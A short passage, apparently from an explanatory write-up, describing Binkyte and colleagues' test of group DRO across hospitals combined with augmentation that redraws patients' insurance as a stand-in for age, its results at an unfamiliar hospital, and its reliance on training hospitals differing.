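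Binkyte and colleagues accept this and tested a method that needs less knowledge. It combines group DRO across several hospitals with augmentation that redraws each patient's insurance as if the patient belonged to the other age group. The developer must know that insurance stands in for age and that hospitals differ, but doesn't need the whole diagram. This method came second overall and did best at the unfamiliar hospital, though it had trained on four extra simulated hospitals. The method depends on the training hospitals being different enough. If the same false cue holds in all of them, training won't discourage the model from using it.
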